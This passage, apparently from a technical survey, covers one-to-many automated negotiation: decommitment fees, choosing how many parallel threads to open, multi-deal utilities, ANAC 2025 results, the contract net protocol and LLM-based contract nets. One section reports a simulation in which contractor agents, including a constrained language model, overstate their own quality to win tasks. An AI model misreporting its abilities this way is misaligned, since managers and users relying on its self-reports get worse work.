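where U is the deal's utility to the buyer, t_c the time of the deal, t_max the buyer's deadline, and f₀ and f_max the fee rates at the start and at the deadline. Take a deal worth 0.58, made at time 6 with a deadline of 10, and a fee rate that rises from 5% to 10%. At time 9, three quarters of the period has passed, so the rate is 8.75% and the fee is 0.58 × 0.0875, or about 0.051. Leaving late costs more because the other side has less time to find a replacement.

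The formula uses the buyer's utility even when the seller leaves, so where the two sides' interests conflict, a seller pays the highest fee to leave the deals that are worst for it. Whoever enforces the fee would also need to know the buyer's private utility.

A new offer has to pass two tests. Its utility must exceed that of the current deal plus the fee for breaking it. It must also score above a threshold τ, where the score is

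μ = (U_new − fee)/E × t/t_max

and E is the best offer that the buyer expects next from any other seller. To predict a seller's next offer, the buyer adds to the latest offer the size of its latest change, multiplied by the ratio of that change to the one before. A seller whose concessions are growing will therefore look likely to concede even more.

Nguyen and Jennings illustrate the tests with four sellers, a deadline of 6, fee rates from 10% to 20% and τ = 0.8. The table shows what each offer is worth to the buyer.

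| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Seller 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Seller 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Seller 4 | 0.11 | 0.21 (deal) | – | – | – |

At time 3, seller 3 offers 0.23. Breaking the deal with seller 4 would cost 0.026, which brings the threshold for switching to 0.236, so the buyer keeps the deal. At time 4, seller 4 leaves and pays 0.0315, and the buyer has no deal. At time 5, seller 1 offers 0.40. The buyer expects 0.252 next from seller 2 and 0.391 from seller 3. The score is therefore 0.40/0.391 × 5/6, or about 0.85, which exceeds 0.8, so the buyer commits.

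The factor t/t_max makes the scoring test very strict early on. At time 3 an offer has to be worth 1.6 times the best one expected from anyone else. The example assumes the deal at time 2, but the test would hardly have allowed it, because the score would have been only about 0.37 even if the buyer had expected no improvement on seller 3's 0.19.

### What the fees did in experiments

Nguyen and Jennings ran 1,000 simulated negotiations for each setting, with up to 30 sellers and eight contract terms. Once a seller had committed, it might receive an outside offer of the highest possible utility. Loyal sellers ignored such offers, loose sellers always took them, and partial sellers took them half the time.

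| Type of seller | Negotiations ending in a deal, fee 5% | Same, fee 100% | Buyer's utility, fee 5% | Same, fee 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | all with an interim deal | all with an interim deal | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Partial | 98% | 92% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Loose | 97% | 84% | 0.61 | 0.46 |

High fees kept the buyer in poor deals it had made early. When the fee was near 100%, the buyer almost never broke a deal, and if the seller then left, the buyer had little time to find another. Loyal sellers were the worst for the buyer when fees were high, because they never broke a deal and so never paid it a fee.

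These results do not support low fees in general. The sellers left deals according to fixed habits, so a higher fee did not make them more reliable, and the experiments showed the drawbacks of high fees without their main benefit. Nguyen and Jennings also measured only the buyer's results, not the sellers' losses when the buyer broke its deals.

They expected a patient buyer, with τ = 0.5, to get better deals but fewer of them than a greedy buyer with τ = 0, which accepted any deal that passed the first test. The patient buyer did get better deals, and it ended with at least as many. The greedy buyer made more interim deals, so sellers could break more of them. The paper still concludes that buyers who want more agreements should be greedier, which contradicts its own results.

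Williams and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their buyer paid a fixed fee of 0.1 to break a deal, and switched only to deals worth at least 10% more than the current deal plus the fee. In the delivery market, a buyer with a deal at 80 and a fee equivalent to 4 would break even by switching at 76, but would switch only at 73.6 or below. They set this margin because an agent can reach only one deal with each counterpart, so switching for a tiny gain uses up an opportunity. When they made the fee infinite, which ruled out switching, no strategy lost more than 0.04 in utility. The agent that set its threshold at random lost the most, because it was the most likely to start with a poor deal. The right to break a deal therefore helps most when a buyer commits too early, and a buyer who forecasts the sellers' offers well seldom needs it.

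## How many threads to open, and how to fit several deals together

The strategies described so far take the set of sellers as given. Because software agents are easy to copy, the owner of a buying agent must also decide how many copies to send out. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, jointly work out the number of copies and the highest price any copy may pay, because each affects the other.

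### The value of one more thread

In their model, a platform has accepted a customer's order and must buy the item from one of N sellers. The delivery deadline leaves time for only one round of negotiation. The platform opens m threads at once, all with the same price cap b. Each seller has a private minimum price, drawn independently from a distribution that the platform knows, and accepts if the cap is at least that high. The chance q that a given seller accepts rises with the cap.

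All m sellers refuse with probability (1 − q)^m, so the chance of at least one deal is S = 1 − (1 − q)^m. On average mq sellers accept and the buyer can use only one of them, which leaves mq − S surplus acceptances. The expected profit is

Π = (V − b) × S − L × (1 − S) − κm − δ(mq − S)

where V is the value of a filled order, L the loss from failing the customer, κ the cost of running a thread, and δ the cost of each surplus acceptance, such as the work of cancelling it or the harm to the buyer's reputation.

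One more thread helps only if the first m all fail and the new one succeeds, which happens with probability q(1 − q)^m. Its net value is therefore

(V + L + δ − b) × q(1 − q)^m − κ − δq

The gain from each added thread is 1 − q times the gain from the one before, while the cost of each stays at κ + δq. At a given cap, the buyer should add threads until the cost of the next one would exceed its gain.

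Xu and Zhu's reference case has 20 sellers, with minimum prices spread evenly from about 0.48 to 1.52. A filled order is worth 1.4, a failed one costs 0.2, each thread costs 0.01, and each acceptance beyond the first costs 0.05. The best plan is to open threads with only 13 of the sellers, with a price cap of 0.648, which each seller accepts with probability 0.161. At that cap, the second thread adds 0.117 to the expected profit, the fifth 0.062, the tenth 0.015 and the thirteenth 0.002, while a fourteenth would reduce it by 0.002.

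### Why more threads mean a lower cap

A higher cap makes every successful purchase more expensive, but it raises the chance of a deal only when every other thread fails. A buyer with one thread has no fallback, so it should accept a higher cap to make a deal more likely. With 13 threads, the other twelve all refuse only 12% of the time, so a higher cap would mostly waste money. Xu and Zhu prove that the best cap never rises as the number of threads grows, provided that each further increase in q costs at least as much as the one before. Williams and colleagues' buyer lowered its target price from 80 to 75 for the same reason when a second seller appeared.

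Here are four plans for the reference case:

| Plan | Threads | Price cap | Chance that one seller accepts | Chance of at least one deal | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, best cap | 1 | 1.040 | 0.539 | 53.9% | 0.092 |
| Cap at the mean price, best number of threads | 4 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 93.8% | 0.269 |
| Best number and best cap | 13 | 0.648 | 0.161 | 89.8% | 0.465 |
| All sellers, best cap | 20 | 0.602 | 0.117 | 91.7% | 0.444 |

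Capping the price at the mean fills more orders than the best plan does, but the buyer pays 1 for an item that it could usually have bought for 0.648.

The best plan also depends on cheap cancellation, because with 13 threads an average of 2.1 sellers accept, and in about 64% of orders at least two do. Raising the cancellation cost δ from 0 to 0.20 cuts the best number of threads from 15 to 9. The cost of a thread, κ, matters even more, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.06 cuts the number from 20 to 4. Some protocols avoid surplus acceptances. In the market where Liu and colleagues trained their seller, talks with all the buyers ended as soon as one price was accepted.

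A wider spread of prices helps a buyer whose cap is below the mean (q less than one half), because the unusually cheap sellers it is looking for become cheaper still. It hurts a buyer whose cap is above the mean (q more than one half), because that buyer must also win over some of the expensive sellers, who become more expensive. In the reference case, raising the standard deviation of prices from 0.30 to 0.35 increases the best plan's profit from 0.465 to 0.519 but lowers a single thread's profit from 0.092 to 0.090.

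### When the plan goes wrong

Xu and Zhu calculated the best plan for 1,944 settings, varying the number of sellers (from 1 to 50), the spread of prices, and the four other quantities in the profit formula. They compared these plans with simpler rules, defining a rule's surplus as how much more it earned than cancelling the order at once would have.

| Rule | Share of the attainable surplus | Settings within 1% of the best plan |
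|---|---|---|
| One thread, best cap | 61.4% | 28.8% |
| All sellers, best cap | 85.7% | 62.8% |
| Cap at the mean price, best number of threads | 72.7% | 8.5% |
| Cap that each seller accepts with probability 0.8, best number of threads | 44.0% | 3.6% |

If the cap is right, contacting every seller is often good enough, mainly because many settings have few sellers. With 50 sellers, though, the best plan opened only 17 threads on average.

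These comparisons favour the best plan because they use the model for which it is optimal. The most important assumption in that model, which Williams and colleagues also made, is that sellers' prices are independent. If fuel becomes expensive, every delivery firm raises its minimum price at once, and a buyer who has opened 14 threads gets 14 refusals. If fuel is cheap, many firms accept together and the buyer has to cancel most of the deals. Xu and Zhu tested this in the market with a standard deviation of 0.35 by giving the factors behind the sellers' prices a correlation of 0.7. The profit of the 14-thread plan fell from 0.519 to 0.042, and their formula implies that the chance of a deal dropped from 90% to about 45%. A planner who knew about the correlation would open four threads, raise the cap from about 0.58 to 0.83, and earn 0.169.

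The buyer must also estimate how likely sellers are to accept each price. With 25 past prices to learn from, the plan scored an average of 0.069 below the best one, and with 1,000 it scored only 0.003 below. But Xu and Zhu gave the planner each past seller's true minimum price. Real records show only which offers sellers accepted or refused, so a planner using them would need more data.

Xu and Zhu designed the planner to control LLM agents, but they didn't run any. Their simulated sellers only compare the cap with a minimum price, so the simulation doesn't test how well an LLM bargains. There is some evidence that LLMs do worse in larger markets. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Liu, Gu and colleagues had five models (since superseded) negotiate 160 purchases of goods and services. They scored each result out of 100, with higher scores for deals that created more joint surplus and split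 it evenly. The average score was 36.4 with one buyer and one seller, and 30.7 with more. The score measures deal quality, not the chance that a seller accepts, so it can't be used directly in the formula. But the drop suggests that the owner of an LLM buyer should estimate q from talks held at the planned scale.

### All at once or one at a time

Opening every thread at once makes sense only because the buyer has no time to try again. Xu and Zhu point out that if the buyer could retry immediately and at negligible cost, contacting sellers one at a time would be at least as good, because the buyer could stop at the first acceptance and never pay for a surplus one. The table applies this to their reference case, with the cap kept at 0.648 and no cost for waiting. Every schedule contacts up to 13 sellers, so each has the same 89.8% chance of a deal.

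| Schedule | Sellers contacted on average | Surplus acceptances on average | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 at once | 13 | 1.20 | 0.465 |
| 7, then 6 more if all refuse | 8.8 | 0.51 | 0.542 |
| One at a time | 5.6 | 0 | 0.599 |

Splitting the threads into just two batches gives most of the saving. A buyer who has time for two rounds, but not for contacting sellers one by one, should therefore rarely contact them all in the first round.

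In Xu and Zhu's model, the buyer fixes the cap before the talks begin and always pays it, so the table leaves out what a buyer can learn during parallel talks. The coordinators described earlier revise their targets as offers arrive, so the case for talking to several sellers at once is stronger for them.

### Deals that depend on one another

A second acceptance is a nuisance to a buyer that needs only one good, but a buyer that needs several goods may need all its deals to succeed. Suppose a buyer needs a delivery and a warehouse slot on the same day. Together they are worth 160 to it, which is also its budget, and either one alone is worth nothing. The four delivery firms have their usual costs of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and there are two warehouses, one that would accept 50 and one that would accept 70.

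*A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* sorts 22 papers by how the buyer's utility depends on its deals. In a single-deal negotiation, the buyer may make and break several agreements but ends with only one, while a multi-deal negotiation can end with several. Nearly half the papers are about single-deal negotiations.

A utility function is local if the buyer can score each deal separately and then combine the scores:

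u(x₁, …, xₘ) = f(u₁(x₁), …, uₘ(xₘ))

A job hunter who collects several offers and takes the best has a local function, because f is the maximum. With a local function, a coordinator can give each thread a target utility and leave the bargaining to an ordinary one-to-one agent. A global function assigns a value only to the complete set of deals. If the buyer of the delivery and the slot pays 75 for the delivery, it gains 25 if the slot costs 60 and loses 75 if there is no slot, so no single target utility for the delivery thread can be right in both cases.

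Most global functions in the survey also have validity constraints, which make any set of deals outside a permitted group worth zero. These constraints can help the agent search. If adding deals can never repair an invalid set, as when a buyer has overspent a fixed budget, the agent can stop as soon as it breaks the constraint. If adding deals can never spoil a valid set, as when a buyer is collecting items and can freely drop extras, the agent can first secure any complete set and then look for cheaper replacements.

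The buyer of the delivery and the slot must be careful with both shortcuts. A delivery at 75 is invalid by itself but becomes valid when the buyer adds a slot at 60. If the buyer then takes a second slot at 55 before cancelling the first, the total rises to 190 and exceeds the budget. An agent in this position needs permission to hold more deals than it can pay for, at least briefly.

The calculations are easier when the deals are for different amounts of the same good. In *Multi-deal Negotiation*, Baarslag (2024) describes a magazine publisher buying ink from several suppliers, and merges two offers by adding the quantities, averaging the unit prices, weighted by quantity, and taking the later delivery date. Three litres at $10 a litre in two days and one litre at $14 in five days become four litres at $11 a litre in five days. If only price and quantity matter, the publisher can sort the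 suppliers by price and buy from the cheapest first. With four suppliers who each have ten litres, that leaves 44 cases to check instead of 14,641 ways to divide the purchase. If delivery dates also matter, the shortcut no longer works without changes.

### Dividing one budget among several goods

An, Lesser and Sim, in *Decommitment in Multi-resource Negotiation*, designed an agent for buyers who need every item on a list and know how much they can spend in total, but have no reservation price for any single item. *Strategic agents for multi-resource negotiation* (An, Lesser and Sim, 2010) gives the example of a computing site that borrows resources from other sites and can run a job only if it gets all of them. The agent negotiates for all the items at once, with several sellers for each. For a few rounds after a deal is made, either side can leave it for a fee. After that the deal is final,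 and the buyer has to pay for the item even if it can't get the others.

In every round, the agent divides what is left of its budget in proportion to a weight for each item:

weight = chance that the talks fail × expected price × a factor for the tentative deals already held

Suppose the factor is the same for both items. The delivery has an expected price of 75 and a 40% chance of failure, so its weight is 30. The slot has an expected price of 60 and a 50% chance of failure, so its weight is also 30. Each therefore gets a ceiling of 80. If one of the two warehouses leaves and the slot's chance of failure rises to 70%, the slot's weight becomes 42, its ceiling rises to 93, and the delivery's ceiling drops to 67. The buyer has moved money to the deal most likely to fail, but it can now afford only the delivery firm whose cost is 60. As the delivery talks get harder, their estimated chance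 of failure should rise, which moves some of the money back. The rule will work only if the agent updates those estimates quickly.

The agent also settles scarce items early. If a warehouse withdraws just before the deadline, the buyer may find no replacement and must still pay for the delivery, or pay a fee to leave it. The agent measures scarcity as

(c/(c + 1))ⁿ

where c is the number of rival buyers and n the number of sellers. This is the chance that no seller ranks the agent first among its customers. With three rivals, scarcity is 0.32 for the delivery, which has four sellers, and 0.56 for the slot, which has two. The agent divides each figure by their harmonic mean, 0.41, and shortens the deadline for any item whose ratio exceeds 1. For the slot the ratio is 1.39. An and colleagues set the new deadline at (ratio + 1/τ − 1)^ε, where τ is the overall deadline and ε is negative. With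 ε = −1, an overall deadline of 20 rounds gives the slot just over two, which seems far too abrupt for one fewer pair of sellers.

The agent can hold several tentative deals for one item as insurance. If it holds more deals than it needs, it drops those that are cheapest to leave. If the total cost of its deals exceeds the budget, it drops the one whose removal leaves it with the highest expected utility. When a deal for an item becomes final, the agent cancels all the others for that item.

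An and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that held one tentative deal per item, kept the same deadline for everything and divided the budget using the known distribution of reservation prices. They ran more than 200 simulations for each setting, with 1 to 15 items to buy. The new agent had the higher average utility, and its lead grew with the number of items. The two were close when deadlines were very short or very long. They were also close when there were ten buyers for every seller, where a buyer could rarely complete a set, and when there were ten sellers for every buyer, where it nearly always could. Because the simpler agent lacked all the new rules, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

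### Deals in sequence, with no way back

An and colleagues' agent can correct mistakes because its deals are tentative. In the main league of the 2025 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), by contrast, each deal is final. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025) describes a center agent that negotiates with several edge agents one after another, by alternating offers. No agent knows another's preferences, and the center's utility depends on the whole combination of deals.

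In the organisers' example, Claire phones Ace and then Bo to arrange dinners. A dinner on Tuesday alone is worth 0.7 to her, one on Monday alone 0.5 and one on Wednesday alone 0.4. Dinners on both Monday and Wednesday are worth 0.9, and any other pair 0.3. If she agrees on Tuesday with Ace, she gets 0.7 for certain. If she agrees on Monday, she gets 0.9 if Bo can do Wednesday and 0.5 if not. If the chance that Bo agrees is p, Monday is worth 0.5 + 0.4p on average, so she should choose it only if p is above one half.

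*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the entrants handled this uncertainty. Pessimistic agents assumed they would make no more deals, so they would have valued Claire's Monday at 0.5. Optimistic agents assumed everything would go to plan, so they would have valued it at 0.9. Contingent agents estimated probabilities, as in the formula with p.

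Estimating probabilities takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of outcomes and opponents. Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025), in *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, count a million combinations for 100 possible outcomes with each of three opponents, and 10¹⁵ for 1,000 outcomes with each of five. RUFL, an agent from Rutgers University, builds a tree of possible future deals and gives the better ones a higher probability. The tree stops at a fixed depth, after which RUFL assumes there will be no more deals. During each negotiation, RUFL refuses every offer and tracks how fast the opponent concedes. It then makes one offer at the last possible moment, based on a curve fitted to the opponent's bids. Waiting carries no penalty in the league because a late deal is worth as much as an early one, but it could lose deals in a market where sellers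 leave.

Seventeen teams entered and twelve reached the final, where every agent played both roles thousands of times. Each agent's final score was the average of its utility as center and as edge.

| Agent | Final rank | Score | Utility as center | Utility as edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 1 (tie) | 0.399 | 0.714 | 0.084 |
| SAC Agent | 1 (tie) | 0.399 | 0.733 | 0.064 |
| UFunAtAgent | 3 | 0.382 | 0.686 | 0.078 |
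| A4e | 4 | 0.369 | 0.650 | 0.087 |
| CARC2025 | 12 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.094 |

The ranking was determined by the agents' utility as center, which ranged from 0.363 to 0.733. Their utility as edge varied only from 0.064 to 0.094, and the last-placed agent had the highest edge utility.

Aydoğan and colleagues argue that ignoring future deals limited the pessimistic agents. Yet they list both SAC Agent, which tied for first place, and UFunAtAgent, which came third, as pessimistic. One possible reason these agents did well is that future deals matter little in some of the scenarios. A job hunter who keeps only the best offer, for example, never loses by having accepted an earlier one. Ignoring future deals does hurt in dinner plans like Claire's, but the published scores are averages over all scenarios, so they don't show how agents did in each kind. SAC Agent also used reinforcement learning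 to set how fast it conceded, which may have made up for its lack of foresight. The ranking was not very stable, since ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) puts UFunAtAgent eleventh of the twelve finalists in the qualifying round.

The league fixed the order in which the center met its opponents, but a real buyer can usually choose it. If Claire had phoned Bo first, she would have learned whether he could do Wednesday before she gave up Tuesday with Ace. At each step, the solver in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses a tree search to pick the next partner, works out the best offer to make, and records any deal before searching again.

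## The contract net: announcing a task, collecting bids, awarding a contract

In a contract net, an agent describes a task once to everyone who might do it, collects their bids and gives the task to the best bidder, instead of exchanging a series of offers with each counterpart as a bargaining agent does. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed this procedure for networks of cooperating computers that had to divide up work without a central controller. The agent that announces a task is its manager, and the agent that wins it is the contractor. An agent can manage one task while carrying out another.

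### Smith's protocol step by step

Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes have plenty of processing power but no sensors, so each needs signal data from a set of sensor nodes. The table shows the four main messages, with a delivery job as a second example.

| Message | In the sensing network | In the delivery market |
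|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Node 25 asks for signal data from nodes that have a sensor and are in area A. Bids must give the bidder's position and sensors by a set time. | The buyer at 100 asks firms with a free van to bid a price by noon. |
| Bid | Node 42 gives its position and lists three sensors. | The seller at 60 bids 76. |
| Award | Node 25 tells node 42 which two of the sensors to use. | The buyer gives the seller the job and the address. |
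| Report | Node 42 sends the signal data. | The seller confirms the delivery. |

The announcement has four parts. A short description lets contractors compare the task with other announced tasks. The eligibility specification stops unsuitable nodes from bidding, which saves messages. The bid specification lists what each bid must contain, so the manager can compare bids on the same terms. The expiry time sets the deadline for bids.

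Managers and bidders both choose whom to work with. A sensor node prefers a nearby manager because communication is easier, so it collects announcements, then bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. The manager wants different types of sensors spread across its area, so it may award contracts to several bidders. No node quotes a price, because all the nodes serve the same system.

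The manager can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. If none has arrived by the deadline, it can take the best bid it has, announce the task again or wait. When an announcement draws no bids, the manager can repeat it and require an immediate reply. The manager then tries again later if every node replies that it is busy, loosens the requirements if every node is ineligible, or waits for the nodes to finish more attractive work if they all rank the task low.

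The contractor sends the manager a final report when it finishes the task. It can also send interim reports, pausing after each one until the manager tells it to continue. The manager can end the contract at any time, which also ends any subcontracts.

A contractor can subcontract by splitting its task and announcing the parts, which makes it the manager for those parts. The seller who wins the delivery, for example, might ask for bids on the last stretch from its depot to the buyer's door. The buyer still deals only with the seller. If the subcontractor's van breaks down, the seller notices and announces the stretch again. Repeated subcontracting builds a hierarchy of managers and contractors that nobody planned.

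### The standard version

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) published a standard version of the protocol. The manager sends a call for proposals with a deadline. Each contractor replies with a proposal or a refusal, and the manager automatically rejects late proposals. After the deadline, the manager sends an acceptance or a rejection to each contractor that made a proposal. The winner later reports that it has either done the task or failed.

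If the manager calls n contractors and j of them make proposals, a single award takes n calls, n replies, j acceptances or rejections and one final report:

messages = 2n + j + 1

With four sellers who all bid, that makes 13 messages, compared with 32 for four bargaining threads of eight messages each. In Smith's original protocol the manager sends no rejections, so seven messages are enough if one broadcast reaches every seller. But without rejections, the losing bidders never learn that they are free to offer their vans elsewhere.

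A proposal binds the contractor once the manager accepts it, but the manager may reject every proposal. Contractors therefore bear the risk of waiting, like the sellers whose buyer delays its confirmation. The standard includes no penalty for failure, so parties who want one must add it, for example as a decommitment fee.

A single round gives sellers little reason to bid low unless they expect strong competition. In FIPA's iterated version, the manager can reject some bidders and send the others a revised call. Suppose the sellers at 60, 70 and 80 bid 84, 86 and 88, and the seller at 90 refuses. The buyer rejects the bid of 88 and asks the other two for a price below 80. They bid 76 and 78, and the buyer accepts 76. The second round lowers the price by 8 and brings the total to 16 messages. The process ends when the manager accepts a bid or rejects them all without a new call, or when every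 contractor refuses.

### What a task is worth

Smith let the designer decide how an agent ranks tasks and bids. That is manageable when all the agents serve one system, but competing firms need a common measure. Sandholm (1993) proposed marginal cost, which is how much a task changes an agent's total costs given its other tasks.

Let f(T) be the lowest cost at which an agent can carry out a set of tasks T, and let C be its current tasks. A contractor's cost of adding the tasks T, and a manager's saving from giving them away, are

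c_add(T) = f(C ∪ T) − f(C)

c_rem(T) = f(C) − f(C − T)

A contract reduces the total cost when the contractor's added cost is below the manager's saving. Suppose firm X would save 30 by dropping a delivery to a distant town, and firm Y, which already has a van going there, could add it for 12. X announces the delivery with a maximum price of 30, Y bids 12, and the contract saves 18 in total. A firm's cost for the same job can vary widely from day to day, depending on where its vans are going.

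Sandholm built this rule into TRACONET, in which dispatch centres of different companies trade deliveries. The price was halfway between the announced maximum and the bid, so Y would receive 21. Y could exaggerate its cost, bid 20 and receive 25. Sandholm programmed his agents to bid their estimated cost, so they did not do this. Among self-interested firms, the manager would need a strategy-proof payment rule, under which no bidder gains by misreporting its cost.

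A second difficulty arises when a firm has several bids pending. Suppose a trip to a town costs 60, and a second delivery there on the same trip costs 10 more. A firm that has already bid on the first delivery doesn't know whether the second will cost 10 or 60. Sandholm calls a bid at the lowest possible cost opportunistic and a bid at the highest possible cost safe. The opportunistic bid wins more often, but if the firm wins the second delivery and loses the first, it has to make a trip costing 60 for a price of 10.

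TRACONET's agents compromised by assuming that none of their pending bids would win. In the example this gives the safe bid of 60. But when two jobs need the same van at the same hour, the assumption makes the bid too low, because winning both would force the firm to hire another van. Sandholm tested the system on one week of real delivery data from five centres in Finland belonging to two companies, and reported considerable savings. When agents could have several announcements and bids pending, costs fell faster per round of trading, but a firm sometimes had to honour a contract that lost it money. When each agent could have only one announcement and one bid pending, no firm's costs ever rose.

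The agents also estimated f, because finding the cheapest routes takes too long. They did this by inserting a new delivery into the existing route or removing one from it. A poor estimate can lead a firm to refuse profitable work or accept work at a loss.

### Why trading one task at a time gets stuck

Even with perfect cost estimates, agents that make only profitable contracts can fail to reach the best allocation. Suppose agent A has task 1 and agent B has task 2, and each task costs its holder 5. Either agent could do the other's task for 3, but doing both would cost either agent 11. Swapping the tasks would cut the total cost from 10 to 6, but transferring just one would raise it to 11, so no single-task contract is profitable.

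| Allocation | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own task | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does both | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| B does both | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| They swap | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Taking task 1 would raise B's costs from 5 to 11, so B would charge at least 6, but A would save only 5. The same holds for task 2, so neither agent can award a contract and the total cost stays at 10. A contract to swap the tasks would reduce the total cost to 6, and both agents would gain without any payment.

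Some cases need a contract that transfers several tasks together. Suppose that A has two deliveries to the same distant town, where the trip costs 20 and the second delivery adds 2. Giving away either delivery alone saves A only 2, because A still has to make the trip. Another firm could do one for 12 or both for 14. Transferring one delivery would therefore raise the total cost, but transferring both would save A 22 and cost the other firm 14. Sandholm's TRACONET had already used such cluster contracts in 1993. It looked for deliveries that were next to each other on a route and announced them together.

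Some improvements to a task allocation require an exchange among at least three agents. Suppose that A, B and C each hold one task, at a cost of 5, and no agent can do more than one. A could do B's task for 3, B could do C's for 3, and C could do A's for 3, but each agent's cost for the remaining task is 9. A swap between any two agents raises their combined cost from 10 to 12. If A takes B's task, B takes C's and C takes A's, the total cost falls from 15 to 9.

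Sandholm proved in 1998 that agents may not reach the best allocation even if the protocol allows original (single-task), cluster, swap and multiagent contracts. An OCSM contract, named after the initials of these four types, combines their features in one deal, so it can move any number of tasks among any number of agents at once. He also proved that if agents can make any such contract, every sequence of contracts in which no party loses ends at the best allocation after a finite number of steps. No smaller set of contracts guarantees this.

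If the current allocation isn't the best, one large contract can move the agents straight to the best one, and side payments can divide the saving so that nobody loses. A profitable contract therefore always exists until the agents reach the optimum. Every contract lowers the total cost, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and because the number of allocations is finite, they eventually reach the optimum.

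The guarantee means that the best allocation is always one contract away, but as Vidal points out in *Task Allocation Search*, the agents don't know which contract. Four agents can divide 20 tasks in 4²⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. In large problems, the designer should therefore care more about how good an allocation the agents reach in the time available, and simpler contracts may lead to a better one.

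### Contractors that promise too much

Suppose the buyers at 100 and 85 announce their jobs at the same time, and the seller at 60, who has only one van, bids 76 on both. If both buyers accept, the seller must break one of two binding contracts. But bidding on only one job leaves the van idle more often. If each bid has an independent 30% chance of winning, one bid fills the van 30% of the time and two bids fill it 51% of the time. Both bids win 9% of the time.

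Smith's nodes bid only when idle and submitted one bid at a time, but they could bid again before learning the result. A node that won several contracts queued them, which works for computations that can wait but not for a delivery a customer needs today. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, which would add at least one message per contract, and allowing only one pending bid, which would leave nodes idle while they waited. Sandholm's agents checked before each bid that they could still do all their work if every pending bid won, so a seller with one van following this rule could have only one bid pending.

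In 2004 Aknine, Pinson and Shakun published an extended protocol that postpones commitment. Contractors first send provisional bids, and managers answer with provisional acceptances or rejections. A contractor then sends a definitive bid, which the manager definitively accepts or rejects. The seller can bid provisionally on both jobs, see which buyers want it, and commit to one. The other buyer has not yet definitively rejected its remaining bidders, so it can turn to the next best. The protocol needs more messages, and a contractor with several provisional acceptances can still keep managers waiting.

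Contractors may also overstate their abilities. Smith's nodes gained nothing by misreporting their sensors, but a firm can win work by exaggerating. Suppose one delivery firm bids 75 and truthfully reports that 90% of its deliveries are on time, while another bids 70 and claims 95% but achieves 60%. To a buyer who values a punctual delivery at 100 and a late one at nothing, the first bid is worth 15. The second appears to be worth 25 but is actually worth −10.

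Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, measured this effect in a simulation. A manager distributed 100 tasks among ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which made their reported quality the highest. Prakash then ran ten reasoning tasks with three Claude language models: Sonnet, the smaller Haiku, and a version of Haiku that was limited to one or two sentences per answer but claimed the highest quality.

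| How the manager chose | Simulated output quality (0 to 1) | Score with Claude models (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| By self-reported quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| By verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In both tests, the manager who trusted self-reports always chose an agent that exaggerated. The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. In ten of 36 simulated settings, choosing by self-report did worse than choosing at random, mostly when at least 30% of the agents overstated their quality substantially. The test with real models is weaker evidence, because it had only ten tasks and Sonnet was both a candidate and the judge. Choosing at random also scored as well as choosing by verified quality, so the tasks may have been too easy to show differences between the models.

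In the simulation, the manager that chose by verified quality had access to each agent's true quality. Real managers would need someone to test the agents. Prakash proposes labeling each quality score to show whether the agent reported it, the system observed it in past work, or an outside body certified it. The design does not yet include a certification service. Meanwhile, a manager can keep its own record of each contractor's work, or award a small job before a large one.

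### Too many announcements

A manager with 100 contractors receives up to 100 bids for each task and has to rank them, while every contractor has to read every manager's announcements. Smith's eligibility rules reduce the number of bids, and a manager that knows which contractors are suitable can announce the task only to them. If it knows which contractor it wants, it can send a directed contract, which needs only an award, an acceptance and a report. When most nodes are busy, an idle node can instead announce that it is available and describe the tasks it wants, and a manager with a suitable task awards that task directly.

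Sandholm's contractors had this problem in practice. They received announcements faster than they could process them, partly because they had to check each new bid against all their pending ones. As an agent made more bids, it slowed down and more announcements piled up. Sandholm solved the problem by having agents ignore announcements older than a set limit, since a late bid would probably lose. If many managers compete for the same contractors, another solution is a central market that matches them all.

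### Contract nets of language models

Language models have brought the contract net back, because an LLM agent can read a task description in ordinary language and decide whether to bid. In *LLM-X*, Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) propose an exchange through which people's personal agents would send each other calls, offers and acceptances. A gateway checks the format of each message before passing it on, and the manager can take the first valid offer or wait for all of them.

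Lorenzoni and colleagues tested the exchange with one manager and 5, 9 or 12 contractors. In a 12-hour run with 12 contractors, it completed 806 rounds and delivered 9,672 offers, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds. The agents were simple Python scripts, so the experiment tested the message system, not how language models bid. The manager sent 1,612 calls, twice the number of valid rounds, and in a two-minute test with 12 contractors every second round was empty. The reported completion rate of 100% therefore probably leaves out half the calls. In the two-minute tests in which the manager waited for every offer, it never sent an acceptance, so it awarded no tasks.

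With real language models, most of the delay would come from the models. Prakash puts a typical model response at 0.5 to 5 seconds, so a manager that read 12 bids one at a time, with one response for each, would take 6 to 60 seconds to choose. That is about a thousand to ten thousand times as long as the exchange took to deliver a message.

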